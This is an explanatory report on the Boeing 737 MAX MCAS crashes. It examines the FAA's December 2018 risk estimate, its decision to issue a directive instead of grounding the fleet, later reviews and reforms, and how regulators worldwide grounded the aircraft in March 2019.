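Two witnesses at the hearing gave reasons why a notice might achieve less than the FAA hoped. John Cox, a pilot and accident investigator, said that a crew would face around seven simultaneous failures as the aircraft left the ground, including the loud, distracting stick shaker. He also knew of informal tests in which European and North American pilots had let the aircraft reach a very high speed. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, said that people react within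 a few seconds only if they recognise the cue well and have trained for it, and that competing alerts slow them down.

The Ethiopian crew, who had the directive's instructions, took 38 seconds to use the cutout switches, almost four times the 10 seconds the analysis allowed.

### The risk in the months before a fix

The lifetime figure covers thousands of aircraft that Boeing had not yet built. In the 132 days between the two crashes, airlines were flying an average of about 310 MAXs. The FAA's inputs give the following risk for that period.

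1. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying for 30 years, accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years.
2. At 15.4 crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years, there is one crash for about every 9,350 aircraft-years.
3. Flying 310 aircraft for 132 days adds up to 112 aircraft-years.
4. Dividing 112 by 9,350 gives 0.012, or a 1.2% chance of a crash.

With a fleet life of 45 years, the chance falls to 0.8%. Either way, the chance of a second crash in that time is about 1%, based on the FAA's figures.

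This is why "one crash every two years" is misleading about the near term. That rate applies only when all 4,800 aircraft are in service. With 310 aircraft, the same risk per aircraft produces one crash in about 30 years. Someone who applied the two-year rate in late 2018 would have put the chance of a second crash within 132 days at around 17%, about fourteen times what the FAA's assumptions implied.

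However, the small near-term figure was only as reliable as the assumption about crews. The next table keeps the FAA's malfunction rate and varies only the share of crews that fail.

| Crews that fail | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Chance of at least one crash in the 132 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 11% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 45% |
| 2 in 3 | about 1,030 | 55% |

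The last row is the actual record of the three crews that had faced the malfunction by March 2019.

The FAA can also use TARAM to set a rough deadline for a fix, based on how many days it would take for expected deaths to reach the guideline. With the December inputs, 310 aircraft would reach three expected deaths in about 175 days, so by that measure Boeing had almost six months to correct the software. If 1 crew in 10 fails, the deadline falls to about 18 days.

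The draft handbook's stricter guideline allows one expected death when the FAA is trying to prevent a second fatal crash. Even with the optimistic assumption about crews, it would have left about 58 days from 3 December, until the end of January 2019. Assuming a fleet life of 45 years would have extended that deadline to 1 March, nine days before Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed.

### How the estimate compares with the crashes

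The MAX had suffered roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights when regulators grounded it, according to industry officials working with unofficial data. The Wall Street Journal reported that rate in an article that ProgramBusiness reposted as *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The FAA's estimate works out at one crash in about 14 million flights if a MAX makes four flights a day, so the observed rate was about 27 times higher.

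The gap is wider when measured by time in service. The fleet had accumulated very roughly 290 aircraft-years, or one crash per 145 aircraft-years, which is about 64 times the FAA's figure of one per 9,350. The two comparisons differ because nobody involved was using an exact count of flights.

A rate based on two crashes is also very uncertain. If crashes happen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the average number of crashes over the same amount of flying is 0.24 to 7.2. The true rate could have been as low as one crash in 1,200 aircraft-years or as high as one in 40. Stopping the count just after a crash also makes the rate look higher than it is. But even the low end of that range is about eight times the FAA's estimate.

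The period between the crashes is a fairer test of the FAA's estimate than one that includes Lion Air 610, because the estimate assumed crews had the directive. The FAA's inputs imply 0.012 expected crashes in that period, and one occurred. Either the FAA was right and an event with a probability of about 1 in 80 happened, or its estimate was too low. One crash is not enough to show by how much, and the low end of the range based on this period is only twice the FAA's figure.

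The FAA seems to have been about right on how often vanes would fail, and almost all of its error came from assuming that 99 crews in 100 would cope with a malfunction. Its inputs implied about three malfunctions in the fleet's first 290 aircraft-years, and MCAS malfunctioned on three flights, two of them with the same faulty vane. For the 132 days between the crashes, the inputs implied 1.2 malfunctions, and there was one. However, the FAA already knew about the Lion Air flights when it chose its inputs, so only the Ethiopian flight is an independent check.

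The December figures therefore implied that about one more crew would have to deal with the malfunction before the middle of March, which is not obvious from the 1% figure. A second crash would then depend on how those two pilots reacted.

### How the FAA defended the analysis

Stephen Dickson, who became the FAA's Administrator in August 2019, said the agency had used the analysis to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS. In written answers to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA described TARAM as one of several tools and said it helps the agency's Corrective Action Review Board, a panel of experts, reduce or eliminate a risk. The FAA also said it would never accept a risk of further accidents without acting at once. By the time the analysis was finished, the directive was in force and work on a new design had begun. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its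 own TARAM analysis was consistent with the FAA's conclusions.

In the FAA's defense, it had already issued the directive when it estimated that there would be 15 crashes. But it made that estimate assuming that nearly every crew would follow the directive, so the directive cannot count as a response to it. Only the new software could lower the estimate, and airlines did not have it yet.

Dickson also told the hearing that the FAA had not really known the root cause of the accident at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's written answers, in which it said it knew after the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to trim the nose down. But it had no tested estimate of how crews would respond.

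The Department of Transportation's Inspector General later found that the FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with its usual process, but identified areas for improvement, according to HSToday. This clears the staff of breaking the rules, but it also means the FAA could produce and accept an estimate like this one while following its usual process.

FAA staff presented the TARAM analysis to the review board in Seattle on 28 November, 12 December and 6 February, and the board kept to the plan of a warning followed by a redesign. The analysis did not reach everyone who needed it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA official who called the Lion Air crash a "one off" in February, told the committee he had not known of it.

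### The National Academies review

The National Academies panel published its review in 2022. The Columbian reported that the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel. The criticisms therefore concern the method in general, but several apply closely to the MAX.

The panel found that TARAM could not properly assess how reliable crews are in the situations they actually face. When engineers lacked data on the chance that a failure would end in disaster, they mostly relied on their own judgement. The nuclear industry and NASA have more systematic methods. An analyst breaks a task into small steps, takes an error rate for each step from simulator sessions or similar data, adjusts the rates for factors such as stress, fatigue and training, and combines them. These methods have weaknesses too, and the panel noted that the older ones work poorly when a situation changes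 by the minute. But they would at least have required an analyst to consider what else was happening in the cockpit while the trim moved.

The National Academies also warned that analysts who overlook a connection between failures will usually underestimate the risk. On the MAX, the bad vane that set off MCAS also set off alerts that made it harder for the crew to work out what was wrong. A crew failure rate taken from simulator exercises with a single clear fault would have been too low for that situation. TARAM did not model common-cause failures numerically and left them to the judgement of the review board.

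The panel also objected that the FAA compared a single best estimate with its guidelines and paid little attention to how far off the estimate might be. The National Academies proposed calculating a range instead. If the whole range lies on one side of the guideline, the decision is clear. If the guideline falls inside the range, the FAA should collect more data or give more weight to other safety principles, such as having a backup. For the MAX, the lifetime risk was far above the guideline on any reasonable assumption, so the aircraft clearly needed a fix. The short-term risk was uncertain, meeting the three-death guideline if 1 crew in 100 failed but exceeding it within weeks if 1 in 10 did.

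The panel also found organisational problems. No documented procedure required an independent expert to check a TARAM result or the decision based on it. The FAA's main system for sharing safety data did not cover operations worldwide, a serious gap because both MAX crashes happened abroad, and requests for data could take months. The panel also said that the Administrator and senior staff must know about and understand the results for any defect with serious consequences. Its report made 13 recommendations, with deadlines of 6 to 18 months, according to Flying.

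The panel accepted the definitions of risk and the practice of following a chain of events from a fault to an accident, and did not reject TARAM itself. Without some method of this kind, the FAA would have no consistent way to decide which of the many reported defects to deal with first.

### What the FAA has changed

In September 2021 the FAA's Seattle office, which handles Boeing aircraft, issued a new safety manual. Its criteria classify a condition as unsafe if a foreseeable single failure could cause a catastrophe, whatever the calculated risk. MCAS would clearly have met that test. However, the National Academies found that the manual still ranked the urgency of a fix by only two TARAM results: the 90-day risk and the time until the expected deaths reach the guideline. The time allowed to correct a fault like the one in MCAS would therefore still depend on an estimate of how crews behave.

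The draft handbook partly addresses the other criticisms. It recommends that engineers repeat the calculation with high and low values when an input is very uncertain or the consequences are severe, and it names human reliability as a typical input to vary. It also calls for checking whether the engineers' figures would have predicted past accidents. That check is of limited use for a new aircraft, which has little history to compare with.

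The draft otherwise keeps to the old approach. It tells engineers to use their best estimates, not deliberately cautious values, because an exaggerated risk could draw staff away from more serious defects. It also advises them to vary only one or two inputs at a time, although the National Academies had asked for an account of how all the main uncertainties combine. That will be a real weakness for many defects, but changing one input would have been enough for the MAX. An engineer who replaced 1 in 100 with 1 in 10 would have seen the chance of a second crash by 10 March rise from about 1% to 11%.

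## Choosing between a warning and a grounding after the first crash

While Boeing corrected MCAS, the FAA could protect passengers by telling pilots how to handle a malfunction, restricting the aircraft, having the software disabled, or grounding the fleet. It chose to instruct the pilots nine days after Lion Air 610 crashed, and did not change course during the rest of the 132 days between the crashes. That choice was reasonable in early November but much harder to justify in December, when the FAA had a worrying risk estimate and the repair was months away.

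### Instructing the pilots

When the FAA (2020) cleared the MAX to return to service, it reported that its staff had made a preliminary risk assessment on 5 November 2018 and concluded that the agency had to act urgently. On 6 November the FAA told foreign regulators that an emergency airworthiness directive was coming, and it issued the directive the next day. It called the directive an interim action and instructed Boeing to deal with the flight control software.

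Boeing had sent airlines its own bulletin on 6 November. It accurately described the repeated nose-down trim that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause, but did not name MCAS. It told pilots to move both cutout switches and presented this as the existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer.

The FAA's directive made this advice mandatory. Crews had to run the checklist if the stabilizer moved without their command and they noticed at least one of nine signs, such as a stick shaker activating on only one side, airspeed readings that disagreed, or an autopilot that would not engage. The FAA warned that the aircraft could otherwise lose a lot of altitude and hit the ground.

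Airlines could put instructions in their manuals within days, without cancelling a flight or fitting new equipment, and the crew of 28 October had already shown that the cutout switches worked.

Pilots still had to recognise the problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) criticises Boeing for not warning crews that several of the signs could appear at once. It cites a 2016 dissertation in which Michael Gillen, of the University of North Dakota, concluded that startled pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the committee that the startle factor "is real and it is huge". In 60 seconds, MCAS could act two or three times if the pilots kept trimming against it and releasing the switches.

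The instructions also mentioned that pilots could use electric trim to take the load off the control column before moving the cutout switches. The FAA did not require this step, although it could matter a great deal. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the electric trim with the stabilizer at 2.3 units and could not move it back by hand.

### Why the directive did not name MCAS

The FAA's engineers had mentioned MCAS in their draft of the directive. A manager told them at the last minute to take it out, according to a New York Times investigation that the House committee cites. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA Administrator in August 2019, later said the agency left MCAS out because its role in the crash was still unclear and because a name that appeared nowhere in the pilots' manuals might confuse them in an emergency. The agency wanted crews to recognise a runaway stabilizer and respond, not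 to troubleshoot MCAS.

Mica Endsley, the human factors specialist who testified in December 2019, disagreed. She told the committee that the directive left pilots without a proper understanding of what MCAS did. Its long list of signs did not point clearly to an MCAS malfunction, which looks different from an ordinary runaway stabilizer. The FAA also had not required any training.

The omission mattered for only a few days. On 10 November, after many requests from airlines, Boeing sent all 737 operators a technical description of MCAS that used its name. Newspapers reported on the system within 48 hours.

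Dickson's argument has some merit for a pilot in the middle of an emergency, who needs to know which switches to move, but less for one studying the directive before a flight. A pilot who knew that one bad vane could set off both the alerts and the trim would have been better prepared to connect them. Leaving out the name was a mistake, but there is little evidence that it contributed to the second crash, as the Ethiopian crew reached for the right switches within 40 seconds.

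### Restricting the aircraft or disabling MCAS

The FAA could have limited how airlines used the MAX, for example by requiring crews to compare the readings from the two vanes before every take-off. The Lion Air readings differed by about 21 degrees on the take-off roll, so a check might have kept that aircraft on the ground. It would not have helped the Ethiopian crew, whose vane failed just after lift-off.

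Airlines could also have flown with the flaps extended, since MCAS could not act then. They later used this method to move some grounded MAXs without passengers. But extended flaps add drag and limit speed, so airlines could not have flown their normal schedules this way.

Disabling MCAS would have removed the fault from every aircraft. Pilots could not do this themselves without also losing their electric trim, so Boeing would have had to write new software and the FAA would have had to approve it. Boeing had added MCAS to meet the FAA's requirements for how an aircraft handles near a stall, so the FAA would also have had to waive those requirements. Disabling MCAS might still have been worthwhile, because airline pilots rarely come close to a stall. But Boeing would have needed flight tests to establish that, and they would have used up much of the time saved by not waiting for a proper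 repair.

Simulator training was the most practical of the intermediate measures. The FAA could have required every MAX crew to practise handling an MCAS malfunction with all its alerts. That would have conflicted with one of Boeing's main goals for the MAX, that pilots who already flew the 737 should not need simulator training. On 30 January 2019, Boeing was still proposing that pilots moving to the MAX should only have to read about the redesigned MCAS. It told the FAA that the differences MCAS made did not affect pilots' knowledge, skills or abilities, or flight safety.

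The FAA replied on 1 March that it would evaluate the proposal but was concerned that the change did not qualify for training by reading alone. Such training is enough only if a pilot could skip or forget the material without making the flight less safe. Boeing and the FAA scheduled the simulator evaluation for 13 March, but the second crash happened on 10 March.

### Grounding the fleet

A grounding would have removed the danger without relying on pilots. The FAA could also have lifted it if the fault had proved less serious than it looked.

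The obvious objection to grounding the 737 MAX was that only one had crashed. Regulators rarely ground an aircraft type after a single accident, because many accidents have causes specific to one flight, and Lion Air 610 had a badly repaired sensor and a confused maintenance history. A grounding would also have taken about 240 aircraft out of service with no certain return date.

No national regulator grounded the MAX between the crashes. China was the first to ground it, on 11 March 2019. In the days after Lion Air 610 crashed, Indonesia announced that it would inspect its MAX 8s, according to a CNN report that the House committee cites. Inspectors could find a bad vane, but every aircraft that passed would still have the faulty software.

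The other regulators' inaction does little to support the FAA, because they knew less. Peter DeFazio, the chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, said at its December 2019 hearing that no one outside the FAA and Boeing had seen the estimate of about 15 more crashes. Foreign regulators had the directive, which described the MAX's unsafe condition as one that pilots could handle.

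### A fix in six weeks

The case for waiting depended on how soon Boeing could replace the software. On 27 November 2018, Boeing officials met the Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines' 15,000 pilots. In a recording of the meeting, one official called MCAS "a little bit of software" in the flight control system and said he expected Boeing to finish the changes in "maybe six weeks-ish", or by about 8 January. The company was already considering letting MCAS act only once for each false reading.

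The pilots were angry that nobody had told the Lion Air crew about the system. The Boeing officials replied that the procedure for a runaway stabilizer was the same whatever the cause. They also said that the only thing worse than a tragedy like this would be another one.

Two weeks later, on 11 or 12 December, the FAA's review board considered the risk analysis and left the plan unchanged. Boeing had described the fix as weeks away, but by mid-December or soon afterwards the FAA expected it by July 2019, about seven months after the meeting with the pilots.

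A partial shutdown of the US government from 22 December to 25 January may explain the delay. Press reports in March 2019 said the shutdown had stopped work on the fix for five weeks, but some work clearly continued, because FAA engineers held detailed meetings with Boeing about MCAS in early January. Boeing submitted its proposed software for certification on 21 January, almost two weeks later than its own forecast implied and only four days before the shutdown ended.

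Even if the FAA had made no progress during the 35-day shutdown, the six-week forecast would have slipped only to 12 February, almost four weeks before Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed. The House committee also mentions the July date in its account of the December analysis. If the FAA had already settled on July by December, the shutdown cannot have caused the longer schedule. It may have slowed the early discussions, but it explains little of the gap between January and July.

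Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the same software after the first crash. Airlines received nearly 150 more MAXs before the second crash, bringing the fleet to 387. One of them, delivered in mid-November, was the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft that crashed. If deliveries had stopped on 29 October, the fleet would have done about a fifth less flying before the second crash. Aircraft already in service could have kept flying, so the FAA could have reduced exposure to the faulty software at much less cost to airlines than a full grounding.

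### The FAA's reasons for waiting

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, gave the committee's staff the clearest defence of the decision. "Pilots are part of the system," he said, and the FAA relies on them to do certain things. The staff asked whether he was alarmed to learn that MCAS used one sensor, that Boeing had not assessed the redesign properly and that the alert for disagreement between the vanes did not work on most aircraft. He said he was not, because the cockpit design relied on pilots to intervene.

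Regulators expect pilots to handle engine failures and many other emergencies, so they do not ground an aircraft just because an engine might fail. But pilots practise engine failures repeatedly in simulators, whereas most MAX pilots had never practised an MCAS malfunction and did not know until November that one could happen.

The FAA's second reason was that the investigation had barely begun. Indonesia's preliminary report, released on 27 November, contained no analysis, and the investigators had compiled it before anyone recovered the cockpit voice recorder, according to the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). The FAA could not yet know what the pilots had said to each other or why they had not used the cutout switches.

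That was a good reason to be cautious about blaming the crew, but a weaker one to keep the plane flying, because the FAA already knew what the software did with a false reading. Dickson later wrote that when the agency issued the directive, it had already decided that the permanent solution was a design change. An FAA spokesman said it was clear "from the beginning that an unsafe condition existed", according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*.

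The spokesman added that risk analyses of this kind often overstate the danger as a precaution. But this one assumed that 99 crews in 100 would cope, which is not a cautious assumption. Boeing told Fox Business that the bulletin, the directive and the schedule for the new software were consistent with the FAA's analysis and its established process.

Finally, the FAA could point to its own estimate that MCAS would cause one crash in about 14 million flights. Airlines worldwide were then having roughly one fatal accident every few million flights from all causes, so the defect would have made a MAX somewhat, but not drastically, more dangerous than a comparable jet. But if 1 crew in 10 failed to counter MCAS, the defect alone would cause a crash every 1.4 million flights.

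### The House committee's objections

The committee's staff concluded that the FAA and Boeing gambled that a bulletin and a directive would be enough. In their view, the FAA knew the main cause of the crash and had estimated that it would cause more crashes, but let the fleet keep growing. They also argued that both were too quick to blame the Lion Air pilots.

Michael Stumo, whose daughter died on the Ethiopian flight, made the same objection more bluntly in *Statement of Michael Stumo* (2020). He told the Senate that people could argue about what Boeing and the FAA should have known before Lion Air 610 crashed, but that the two had no excuse afterwards.

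The committee's best evidence comes from a presentation Boeing gave the FAA on 17 December 2018. Boeing said its engineers had identified false readings from a single vane as a possible failure, but had relied on their own judgement and not analysed them in the assessment of single and multiple failures. Boeing nevertheless concluded it had broken no rules. Even if the FAA accepted that conclusion, it could have asked why it should trust the safety case for an aircraft whose most dangerous known failure nobody had analysed.

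Some of the committee's criticism depends on hindsight. At the 2019 hearing DeFazio said the second crash had shown the FAA's analysis to be correct, but the analysis put the chance of a crash that soon at only about 1%. The committee also emphasizes the 2012 simulator test, but the FAA could not have acted on a result that Boeing apparently never shared with it.

### What the facts of December 2018 supported

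Even without that test, the second crash or any later investigation, the FAA knew by 17 December that a single false reading would make any MAX trim nose-down repeatedly. It knew that two crews had faced this and one had lost the aircraft, that the alert for disagreeing vanes did not work on most of the fleet, and that the safety assessment had a serious gap. It also knew that Boeing was delivering more than one new MAX a day and that the repair was probably more than six months away.

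The long wait for the fix changes the calculation. If deliveries had continued at the same pace, the fleet would have flown about 227 aircraft-years between 3 December and 1 July. At the FAA's malfunction rate, the chances of a crash before the fix arrived are as follows.

| Crews that fail | Chance of at least one crash by 1 July 2019 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 70% |

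The first row, which assumes that 99 crews in 100 coped, corresponds to about 4.6 expected deaths, or about three if the aircraft stay in service for 45 years instead of 30. Even on that assumption, a repair in July would have reached or exceeded the draft handbook's guideline of three deaths and exceeded the stricter guideline of one.

The FAA could have tested that assumption by asking ordinary airline crews to fly a simulator in which one vane failed just after take-off, with all the alerts and no warning of what was coming. If 1 crew in 10 would fail, a trial with 30 crews has a 96% chance of including at least one failure. If half would fail, a trial with 10 crews is almost certain to include one. Showing with 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 100 would fail requires about 300 successes in a row.

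Boeing had a MAX simulator at its training centre in Miami, but engineers would first have had to make sure it reproduced MCAS and its alerts accurately. Volunteers in a trial would also have been more alert than a crew on a routine flight, so a bad result would have been stronger evidence than a good one.

A careful regulator could have issued the same directive on 7 November, since it was fast and better than nothing, and Boeing was talking about having new software within weeks. By mid-December, the same regulator should have stopped deliveries, ordered simulator trials and set a January deadline for Boeing to show that ordinary crews could cope. If Boeing could not show this, the regulator should have grounded the MAX until the new software was ready. The facts did not require a grounding on the day of the first crash, but an untested assumption that crews could cope was not enough to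 justify leaving the fleet in service until July.

The FAA has since adopted a standard that contradicts Bahrami's argument. Before letting the MAX fly again, it required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

### Two groundings without a death

The FAA has acted faster in a case where nobody died. On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire on a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Four days later the FAA announced a review of the 787 but let it keep flying. On 16 January a battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded the 787 the same day.

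On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel covering an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. No one was seriously injured, according to Flying magazine. The next day, the FAA ordered airlines to stop flying MAX 9s with similar panels. According to the FAA, its Administrator, Mike Whitaker, later said the order came "within hours of the incident".

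| | 787 | 737 MAX | 737 MAX 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event | January 2013 | October 2018 | January 2024 |
| Events before the FAA grounded it | Two battery failures | Two crashes | One blowout |
| Deaths | None | 346 | None |
| Time from first event to grounding | 9 days | 135 days | 1 day |
| Aircraft affected | About 50 | 387 | About 171 |
| Instructions that might let it keep flying | None that would prevent a battery fire | Use the cutout switches | None that would secure the panel |

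The FAA did not ground the 787 after one battery failure either. It grounded the aircraft after a second failure nine days later, whereas the two MAX crashes were 132 days apart. The comparison therefore supports the FAA's critics less than it first appears to. But if the FAA had counted MCAS malfunctions instead of crashes, it would have had two by 29 October 2018, on consecutive days. Both involved the same aircraft and the same faulty vane, which made them easier to dismiss than battery failures on two different 787s.

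The 787 grounding also shows that the FAA could ground an aircraft before it knew the root cause. The NTSB finished its investigation of the Boston fire in November 2014, 22 months after the grounding. By then the 787 had long been back in service with a redesigned battery installation. Bahrami had run the FAA directorate responsible for large airliners at the time of the grounding, so he had seen the agency act on incomplete evidence.

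The cost of a grounding probably influenced the decision on the MAX 9. The FAA expected inspections to take four to eight hours per aircraft, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), so officials could order the grounding expecting a short interruption, whereas inspections could not fix the MCAS design fault. The FAA later asked Boeing to revise the inspection instructions, and the MAX 9 grounding lasted nearly three weeks. Cost explains less about the 787, because the FAA grounded it without knowing when Boeing would have a remedy, although only six of those aircraft belonged to a US airline.

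In both of the faster cases, the failure was also plainly mechanical. Investigators had a burned battery or a hole in the fuselage to examine, the aircraft had survived, and nobody could reasonably say that better pilots would have prevented the failure. After Lion Air 610 crashed, the FAA could treat the pilots as part of both the cause and the solution. This is probably the most important difference, because it made a warning look adequate.

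The FAA may also have learned from criticism over the MAX. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that after the Ethiopian crash, FAA officials waited for more detailed data before grounding the fleet. In 2024 they grounded aircraft before investigating. But one case isn't enough to tell how much of that change came from experience and how much from the visible hole in an aircraft.

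The FAA still uses warnings when it judges that a crew can manage the hazard. In June 2025 the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation about a device in the MAX's engines that can damage the oil system after a bird strike and send smoke into the cockpit or cabin. The NTSB was concerned that pilots did not fully understand the danger and asked the FAA to make sure airlines informed them, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. Airlines have kept flying the MAX while Boeing and the engine maker, CFM, work on a software fix.

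The choice between a warning and a grounding has depended heavily on officials' judgement. In 2023 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet, and the FAA agreed, HSToday reported. The Inspector General also found that the FAA lacked measured data on how pilots react to abnormal situations. Without that data, officials following a written procedure would still have to guess how many crews could handle an abnormal situation.

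## Grounding every aircraft in the world

After the second crash, regulators and airlines took eight days to ground every 737 MAX in service. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, and by 18 March all 387 aircraft, flown by 59 operators, were on the ground. The FAA had certified the MAX and knew more about MCAS than any other regulator, but it acted only on the fourth day, when airlines had already parked about two-thirds of the fleet.

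### The first two days

Ethiopian Airlines parked its four other MAXs on the day of the crash, before Ethiopia's civil aviation authority issued a ban on 14 March.

China's regulator acted first, ordering the country's airlines to stop flying the MAX by 6 p.m. Beijing time on Monday 11 March, about 28 hours after the crash. The order covered 96 aircraft, a quarter of those Boeing had delivered. Nine hours after China acted, Indonesia suspended its 11 MAXs so that inspectors could check them. Airlines in Argentina, Brazil and Morocco also stopped flying the MAX that day, without an order from their regulators.

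On the same Monday, the FAA sent other regulators its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019). The agency acknowledged that people were comparing the two accidents, but said it had no data from which to draw conclusions or take action. It left the MAX flying, without explicitly declaring it safe, and listed what it had done since Lion Air 610 crashed. It had checked the instructions for replacing and calibrating angle-of-attack vanes, reviewed Boeing's production processes, and used simulators to verify the procedure in its November directive.

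The FAA also announced that it expected to make Boeing's new MCAS software mandatory by April, earlier than the July date it had been working toward in the winter. This probably did not reassure anyone, because the FAA was telling foreign regulators in the same document that it saw no reason to act and that it would soon require changes to the system under suspicion.

### From Singapore to Washington

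On Tuesday 12 March the bans spread to Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, India and Turkey. Britain had closed its airspace to the MAX by mid-afternoon, when *Europe Preparing to Ground Boeing 737 Max After U.K. Halts Flights* (Katz, Jasper and García Pérez, 2019) reported that a European ban was coming. Ireland's ban took effect at 3 p.m., and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended all MAX flights from 7 p.m. GMT. Two Turkish Airlines flights already on their way to Britain turned back, and a Norwegian flight bound for Israel returned to Stockholm.

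Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, said on Tuesday that a grounding would be premature and that he would board a MAX himself. He reversed his decision on Wednesday morning. That afternoon, about 85 hours after the crash, President Donald Trump announced that the United States was grounding the aircraft too. *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (Reints, 2019) reported the announcement shortly after 3 p.m. in Washington. The FAA let the around 30 MAXs in US airspace continue to their destinations.

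The table counts aircraft by the day their airline stopped flying them. Its total is a few aircraft higher than the FAA's 387, probably because it includes some Boeing had not yet delivered.

| Date | Main decisions | Aircraft stopped | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines | 4 | 4 |
| 11 March | China, Indonesia, Mongolia and several airlines | 129 | 133 |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, India, Turkey, Britain, the EU | 120 | 253 |
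| 13 March | Canada, the United States, Brazil | 132 | 385 |
| 14 to 18 March, or date unknown | Japan, Russia, Mexico, Argentina and others | 7 | 392 |

Most of the grounding orders issued after 13 March affected few aircraft that were still flying. Aeroméxico had parked its MAX aircraft two days before Mexico's regulator acted, and Aerolíneas Argentinas had done so five days before Argentina's did.

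Trump announced the grounding, but Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting Administrator, told senators two weeks later that he had made the decision himself. He said he had kept Trump and the transport secretary informed, but that the power to ground a fleet belonged to the FAA. His testimony is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The State of Airline Safety* (2023), the printed record of the hearing. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had assured Trump by telephone that the aircraft was safe. On 13 March Boeing also recommended temporarily suspending the whole fleet, while declaring its "full confidence" in the aircraft, according to Business Jet Traveler.

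### Which regulator could stop which aircraft

A regulator can ground the aircraft on its own country's register, as China did when it ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX. A country also controls its airspace, so it can refuse entry to aircraft from any register. Australia had no MAX operators, for example, so its ban affected only foreign airlines.

Ireland closed its airspace to the 737 MAX under a 1993 national law, without needing a finding about the cause of the crashes. The Irish Aviation Authority's *IAA Statement* (2019) gives the reason as the "unprecedented loss of two Boeing 737 MAX in recent months".

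EASA had to issue two documents to cover both European and foreign operators. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2019) stopped European operators from flying the MAX, except for one flight per aircraft, without paying passengers, to a place where it could await repair. EASA's *Safety Directive* (2019) stopped foreign airlines from carrying passengers or cargo on the MAX into, within or out of the EU. In both, EASA explained that it could not rule out a similar cause for the two crashes. It also cited the FAA's notice from the day before, which mentioned changes still in development.

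The FAA used a single emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), to bar US airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in US territory. Federal law lets the FAA Administrator issue such an order with immediate effect after determining that a safety emergency exists. An airline has 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

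In March 2019, the FAA did not yet have a finished repair that it could require through an airworthiness directive, so it grounded the aircraft with an emergency order that had no expiry date. When the FAA lifted the order in November 2020, it issued a directive requiring repairs to the existing US fleet before any of those aircraft flew again, as the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022) explains.

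Other regulators could ground the MAX before the FAA did because they did not need its permission to stop relying on its certification. But they could not ground every MAX without the FAA. The United States had 74 MAXs on its register, 72 of them at American, Southwest and United, and those airlines could have kept flying them between US cities whatever Europe or China decided.

Foreign regulators also had less reason to hesitate. Unlike the FAA, they had not approved MCAS or told the world in November that pilots could manage the problem. If the FAA grounded the aircraft, it would mean that its own directive had failed. EASA had no direct access to the investigation, so it could not expect to settle its doubts by waiting a day or two. Calvin Scovel, then the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, told the Senate Commerce Committee that other regulators had felt they "needed to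 drive risk to zero", whereas the FAA had kept looking for data.

### The evidence of 13 March

The most important new evidence was a record of the Ethiopian aircraft's path. Airliners broadcast their position and altitude by radio through a system called ADS-B. Aireon, a Virginia company, receives these broadcasts by satellite, so it could track aircraft where there were no ground stations. Aireon's chief executive, Don Thoma, said in an interview carried by NDTV that the FAA contacted the company on the day of the crash.

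Aireon delivered the data on Monday. Elwell told the senators that the FAA could not produce a reliable track from it until Aireon, with help from Boeing and the NTSB, refined it during Tuesday night. The FAA said it could not refine the data itself (Skift, 2019). On Wednesday morning the agency had a usable track of the six-minute flight, which showed the aircraft climbing and descending in much the same pattern as Lion Air 610.

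Canada moved faster than the FAA, requesting the data late on Tuesday, receiving it overnight and grounding the MAX within hours. PaxEx.Aero therefore concluded that the two regulators had reached different decisions from the same data, and found no indication that Aireon had supplied anything new on Wednesday. This does not necessarily contradict Elwell, because Canada may have requested the same broadcasts after most of the work of turning them into a track was done. It is still awkward that the FAA needed Boeing's help to interpret evidence about Boeing's own aircraft.

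The other new evidence came from the wreckage. Investigators had found the jackscrew, the long screw that tilts the stabilizer, in a nose-down position similar to that on the Lion Air aircraft. The FAA's order didn't name a part. It referred to information about the aircraft's "configuration just after takeoff", which could also refer to the flaps, since they had to be up for MCAS to act.

Until then, FAA officials had been receiving some reports about the configuration that suggested the crash might not involve MCAS, according to the Inspector General's office, as quoted by AVweb. The new information from the wreckage therefore seems to have removed a reason to doubt that MCAS was involved, as well as adding a similarity between the two crashes. This evidence also means that Skift went too far in describing this as the first time the FAA had grounded a commercial fleet on third-party data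 alone.

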